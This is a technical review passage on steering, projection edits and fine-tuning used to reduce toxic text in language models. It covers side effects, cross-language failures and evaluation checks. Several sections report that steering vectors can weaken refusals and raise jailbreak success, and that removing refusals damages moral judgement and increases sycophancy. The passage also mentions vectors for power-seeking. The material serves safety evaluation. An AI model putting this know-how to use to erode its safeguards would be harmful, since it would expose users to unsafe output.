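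In *Detox* (2024), Uppaal, Dey and colleagues proposed a different kind of edit, which projects a toxic subspace out of the model. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. Projection acts on a layer's whole output, so nobody has to classify the units one by one.

If u is a toxic direction of length 1, the projection replaces an output z with

z − u(u · z)

This removes the part of z that lies along u and leaves the rest alone. With several directions at right angles to one another, the edit subtracts one such part for each. If the layer computes z = Wx, the same result comes from editing the weights once:

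W′ = W − uuᵀW

In the earlier two-unit example, the toxic outputs were (3, 1) and (1, 3) and the clean ones were (2, 0) and (0, 2). The groups differ along the diagonal, so u is (1, 1)/√2. The projection turns (3, 1) and (2, 0) into (1, −1), and it turns (1, 3) and (0, 2) into (−1, 1). Later layers now receive the same values for toxic and clean text, but the clean outputs have also changed to values that the layer didn't produce before. This happens because clean text doesn't normally have a value of zero along u, and zeroing a unit causes the same kind of problem.

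The user could instead set the part along u to its average on clean text, which only requires adding a constant to the layer's biases. In the example, this would turn (3, 1) into (2, 0) and (1, 3) into (0, 2), and leave the clean outputs unchanged. Real activations vary along u within each group, so the fit would never be exact.

This kind of edit lies between steering and fine-tuning. It changes the weights, as fine-tuning does, but the user can compute it from the model's own vectors without gradient training. It has the same form as a LoRA update, because uuᵀW is the product of a single column and a single row, so an adapter of rank 2 could represent the removal of two directions exactly. In this case, training and self-conditioning differ only in how they find the weight change.

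### What each method costs

| | Prompting | Steering | Fixed weight edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | None | Often 64 to 1,000 labelled texts | Similar, or a few thousand | 455 texts in the comparison above, 24,576 pairs for DPO |
| Preparation | Writing the instruction | One run of the model per text for simple vectors | One run per text, then arithmetic | Repeated runs with gradients |
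| Extra cost per answer | The instruction's tokens | Very small | None | None if the adapter is merged into the weights |
| Undoing it | Delete the instruction | Set the strength to 0 | Restore the old weights | Remove the adapter or restore the old weights |
| Access | Text input | Activations | Weights | Weights, with enough memory for training |

Steering takes little compute and data to set up. UC San Diego reports that finding a concept and steering towards it took under a minute on one A100 graphics processor, with fewer than 500 examples. Steering also seems to work well with small datasets. In the survey by Wehner and colleagues, activation methods beat fine-tuning in every comparison with fewer than 500 examples, although the bias towards activation papers applies here too. Finding a good strength can easily take longer than finding the vector, because each setting needs its own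 test of toxicity and fluency.

Prompting needs no preparation but adds tokens to every request. A 40-token instruction before a 12-token prompt more than quadruples the text the model has to process, although a provider can store the computation for an instruction that never changes. A user can also try to write a prompt that gets the model to ignore the instruction, which works less directly against an edit to the activations or weights.

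All four methods are easy to undo, so reversibility is a smaller advantage for steering than its supporters sometimes suggest. A user can detach a LoRA adapter, or weaken it by multiplying BA by a number between 0 and 1. Steering is still more convenient when the strength must change between requests or between tokens, as in the conditional methods.

The choice of method often depends on access to the model. Customers of a closed model usually can't use steering, but they can write an instruction, and some providers let them fine-tune. Someone with the weights can combine methods. Wehner and colleagues found four papers that added an activation method to prompting, fine-tuning or a change of token probabilities, and in all four the combination controlled the model better than either method alone.

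## Side effects and failures on new inputs

The comparisons so far mostly measured toxicity, fluency and general knowledge. An intervention can do well on all three and still change how often a model refuses a dangerous request or agrees with a user's mistake. Several studies have looked for such changes, though most steered models towards or away from something other than toxic language.

### How one change spreads

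Adding a steering vector v with strength λ moves an activation along every direction that isn't perpendicular to v. If another concept has a direction u of length 1, the activation's position along u changes by

λ(v · u) = λ‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If v has a length of 20 and the cosine is 0.1, a strength of 1 shifts the other concept by 2. Doubling the strength doubles this shift too, so pushing harder doesn't improve the ratio of wanted to unwanted change.

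If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. For example, three directions spaced evenly in a plane are 120° apart, so moving the activation by 1 along one moves it by −0.5 along each of the others. Researchers call this kind of packing superposition. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) suggest in *SteeringSafety* that superposition causes the side effects they measured, but they say their experiments don't establish this.

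Damping units has the same problem, because related concepts share many of their top units.

Accidental differences between the labelled sentences add further side effects. Better-matched sentences would fix those, but they wouldn't remove an overlap inside the model.

### Steering one safety behaviour changes others

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to make fewer false or unsupported claims, or to show less social bias. They then evaluated the steered models on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety, including areas they hadn't tried to change.

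They measured the intended effect as the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closed, so a rise from 80% to 90% closes half the gap. They measured side effects, which they call entanglement, as the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets. If four other scores change by +10, −6, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √((100 + 36 + 0 + 0)/4), or about 5.8 points. Squaring removes the sign, so improvements count as much as losses, and a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

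The largest losses were in social behaviours, such as agreeing uncritically with users or trying to keep them talking, where one score fell by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering against false claims shifted political opinions by anywhere from 25% further right to 28% further left, depending on the model. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so a user who tested only reasoning after steering would have missed most of the side effects.

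Of these experiments, the one on explicit bias is the closest to reducing toxic language. It tested whether models agreed with toxic statements about demographic groups. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap, partly because the models already scored well. On Qwen 2.5 7B, conditional steering that reduced bias in multiple-choice questions about stereotypes could increase agreement with toxic statements, even though both behaviours are called "bias".

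Siu and colleagues limited side effects by discarding any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. They set the limit at 0.1 for the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Without this filter, these side effects, called entanglement, often more than doubled when they steered refusals or false claims.

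Replacing the filter with a gate like the one in conditional activation steering usually reduced side effects compared with using neither. The gate worked less well for bias, because the test prompts resembled the harmless instructions used to set it up and it opened too often. It also failed to protect Llama 3.1 8B during steering against claims that contradicted the supplied text, and the model became easier to jailbreak, much more biased and worse at moral judgements.

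### Twenty-three methods and eleven side effects

SteerScope, a set of tests from October 2026, covers more methods and more kinds of damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested most of the methods on adding each of 500 concepts to the model's answers.

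One of the 15 metrics rates, from 0 to 2, how clearly the concept appears. Eleven measure side effects: fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

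The researchers combined the side effects into one score by dividing the amount each metric worsened by that metric's range, then averaging the eleven results. A score of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their range.

Every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting method also had a higher combined side-effect score. A-PSR, which trains a steering direction and a gate for every layer, expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but had combined side-effect scores of 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one.

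An equal-weight average could favour prompting by accident, so the researchers also tried a million random weightings of the eleven metrics. When all weightings were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws produced no method that beat prompting on both measures. When the weightings concentrated on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find an activation method that suits them better than prompting.

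Methods that compute a direction from activation statistics generally had a worse trade-off than methods that train one with gradients. This counts against self-conditioning in particular, since the difference in means is one of the methods based on activation statistics.

### Losing the question in another language

The researchers then gave the steered models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each result with the unsteered model's result in the same language, so the table shows the effects of steering rather than, for example, the model's weaknesses in Korean. Scores use the 0-to-2 scale and cover 50 concepts. The first number in each cell is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages.

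| Model | Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| | A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| | Difference in means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
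| | A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |

The difference-in-means vector added the concept about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but on the smaller model it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much in those languages. Measuring only the intended effect would have made the vector appear to work equally well in all five languages.

Many other methods showed the same pattern. On the smaller model, relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods that had a clear effect in English, and fluency fell more for 9 of them. On the larger model, the researchers' full results show relevance falling more outside English for 14 of 15 methods and fluency for 10. Prompting also lost more relevance outside English, though the losses stayed small.

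### What this implies for removing harm

SteerScope mostly tests adding concepts. In the earlier comparison on eight models, prompting also beat steering at that task, but steering was better at removing toxicity. SteerScope's ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method would produce less toxic text.

The 23 methods also do not include AurA, Linear-AcT or the gated methods tested on toxicity. Single-layer interventions used layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger one. The best layer for steering against toxicity could be a different one.

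The side effects are more likely than the ranking to carry over to toxicity steering, because adding any vector also shifts activations along directions other than the intended one. Reducing toxicity may need weaker steering than making an answer about mathematics mention carrots, and weaker steering would do less damage. SteerScope and *SteeringSafety* don't settle this, because neither ran its full set of tests on a model steered to write less toxic text.

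In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests and to make fewer claims that a source doesn't support. They tested whether steering preserved fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserved behaviours closely related to the target, and whether it still preserved those behaviours when the inputs changed. The steered models largely met the first two requirements but consistently failed the third. A method can therefore pass a careful test on familiar prompts and still make a model less safe on unfamiliar ones.

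### Weaker refusals under attack

A steering vector can make an instruction-tuned model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the vector is unrelated to refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors made with contrastive activation addition changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and that the changes were larger in larger models. Steering also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

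Steering vectors can make a model less safe, partly because they can overlap with a direction that, when added to the activations, makes the model refuse requests. The cosine between the steering vector and this refusal direction predicts how much safety the model loses. Removing the overlap restored only part of the lost safety.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci tried to find the responsible part of the vector directly. They removed a direction r from the steering vector v, using the same projection that *Detox* applies to a model's weights. For example, if v is (4, 3) and r is (0, 1), the cleaned vector is (4, 0).

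The difficult part is choosing r. Li and Kasneci start from the probabilities of words that often begin a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot". If p(s) is the unsteered model's probability for such a word and q(s) is the steered model's, the loss on harmful requests is

Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

Suppose steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.6 to 0.3. That word then adds 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42, to the loss. If steering raises the probability to 0.8, the word lowers the loss by about 0.17. The loss therefore falls when the model refuses more often than the original did, so minimizing it could easily make the model refuse everything.

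Two constraints guard against this. One limits how far the cleaned vector's output may differ from the original vector's on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. The other limits refusals of harmless requests. Gradient descent adjusts r, and the weight of each constraint rises whenever r violates it. The language model's own weights stay frozen, but the method is a borderline case of self-conditioning for the same reason as LinEAS. (Li and Kasneci call it CAST, although it is unrelated to conditional activation steering.)

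They tested vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer, averaged over these three traits and seven scenarios, one with plain requests and six with jailbreaks.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
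| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Some failures were much larger than the averages. In the worst combination of trait and attack, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 51.2% of requests with the original vector, compared with at most 4.7% without steering. Removing the learned direction reduced the worst-case rate to 8.3%.

The problem was much less visible with plain requests. At a strength of 1, the original vectors raised the rate of unsafe answers on Qwen 2.5 7B by only 0.6 points for plain requests, but by 24.1 points when the prompt told the model not to use refusal phrases. The learned direction also helped against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci hadn't used to fit it.

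The cleaned vectors' steering effect averaged 105% of the original on Qwen 2.5 7B, 113% on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on Qwen 2.5 14B. Li and Kasneci suggest that some values exceed 100% because the harmful part had been working against the intended effect. Rescaling could also contribute, since their general formula restores the vector's original length after the projection. In the example above, that would turn (4, 0) into (5, 0), which pushes harder in the remaining direction. Their formula for a single direction leaves this step out, so it isn't clear whether rescaling affected these results.

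The cleaned vectors raised false refusals only slightly, by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The constraint was essential to keeping this increase small. In a test with one trait on Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the constraint raised false refusals by 13.2 points, and dropping both constraints raised them by 50.4.

None of the three traits is toxicity, so these figures don't measure how much a detoxifying vector would reduce safety. Such a vector could plausibly make a model less safe, because moving activations from toxic text towards clean text may also weaken the signal that a request is harmful, and refusals probably depend on that signal. Reversing a vector's sign doesn't guarantee safety, because on Llama 3.1 8B both signs made some attacks more successful. Suau and colleagues warned in 2022 that people could also use their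 expert-unit method to induce offensive text.

### The same vector on different inputs

Steering can do the opposite of what the user wants on some inputs even when it works on average. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on individual questions from 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the answer without the target behaviour from the logit of the answer with it. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope of that line is the question's steerability.

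If the difference in logits for a question is 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 0.8 and the vector works as intended. A negative slope means the vector makes the target behaviour less likely. If half the questions have a slope of 0.8 and the other half −0.4, the average is 0.2, which looks like a modest success even though the vector fails on half the questions.

On several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the target answer was "A" or "B". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when making the vectors, so balancing them alone didn't prevent the problem.

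Steerability on the original prompts predicted steerability on prompts with added instructions reasonably well, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both sets of prompts. This is inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

Both models are old, and the tests didn't involve writing, so the proportion of failures may be quite different for toxic text. Later work has mostly tried to predict which vectors will be unreliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 similar datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions.

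Suppose one dataset has two pairs with differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another has two pairs with differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3). Averaging the differences gives the same steering vector, (1, 0), for both datasets. Each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with that vector in the first dataset, but only 0.32 in the second. The vector would probably be less reliable for the second dataset because it barely resembles either of the changes it averages. A user can compute these cosines before generating any text.

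Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the vector's direction separated the positive and negative examples well. He concludes that a straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. This fits the clusters that Abdullaev and colleagues found in activations on harmful instructions, and it suggests that collecting more examples won't always help.

Small datasets also make the results vary. Yang, Jiang and colleagues fitted the difference-in-means vector on five different samples of 24 examples per concept. On Gemma 2 2B, their overall score improved by 0.027 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.039 between samples. At that sample size, whether the vector helped depended largely on which examples they drew.

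### Checks before use

A user should settle on the method and its strength before starting these checks, because a result at one strength may not hold at another, as happened with Hewitt's vectors. The user should then run the same new prompts on the altered model, the unaltered model, and a version with a plain instruction to avoid toxic language. Saving several answers per prompt lets the user count the prompts on which the intervention made the answers worse.

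1. **Held-out harms.** Test kinds of harm that the labelled sentences didn't include. If the sentences were mostly insults, try threats, disinformation and advice on self-harm, along with harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. In a failure, the toxicity score falls while another harm stays as common as before or becomes more common. A person or a judge model needs to read the answers, because a toxicity classifier can miss harms that are politely worded.

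2. **Harmless requests on sensitive subjects.** Ask how to kill a frozen computer program, what a religious festival celebrates or where to find support after an assault. Include text in dialects that classifiers tend to overrate as toxic. A refusal is the obvious failure, but the model may also give a vague answer or avoid naming the group in the question. Small tests prove little here. If the model refuses none of 300 independent requests, the true refusal rate could still be about 1%.

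3. **Other languages.** Translate the same prompts and score relevance, fluency and toxicity separately. The typical failure in SteerScope was an answer that contained the intended concept but had less to do with the question. With a conditional intervention, also count how often the gate opens on harmless text in each language. A gate that opens on nearly all of it has probably mistaken the language for the harm. One that stays closed on harmful text provides no protection.

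4. **Long outputs.** Most of the toxicity tests described earlier score short continuations, and SteerScope's judge saw at most 128 tokens. If each stretch of 20 tokens had an independent 0.5% chance of containing something toxic, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 22% chance. Generate answers as long as those that users will get, and score the beginning, middle and end separately. Failures include loops, a gradual drift away from the question and toxic text that returns after a clean opening.

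5. **A random-direction control.** Replace the steering vector with several random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and tokens. For damping, use random sets of units with the same factors. If the random versions reduce toxicity about as much, the reduction probably comes from general damage to the model. If they do as much harm to fluency but don't reduce toxicity, the size of the push is the likely cause of the damage, and a lower strength or a gate may help.

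Random vectors are a weak control because they are nearly perpendicular to most directions the model uses. Shuffling the toxic and clean labels before computing the difference in means gives a stricter control, since the resulting vector reflects real variation between sentences. This vector is usually much shorter than the real one, so a fair comparison requires rescaling it to the same length. In SteerScope, vectors from shuffled labels added almost none of the intended concepts and lowered relevance or fluency in English by at most 0.03 points. The real difference in means lowered them by 0.14 to 0.38 points, which suggests that much of the damage came from its direction, if the two vectors were about equally long.
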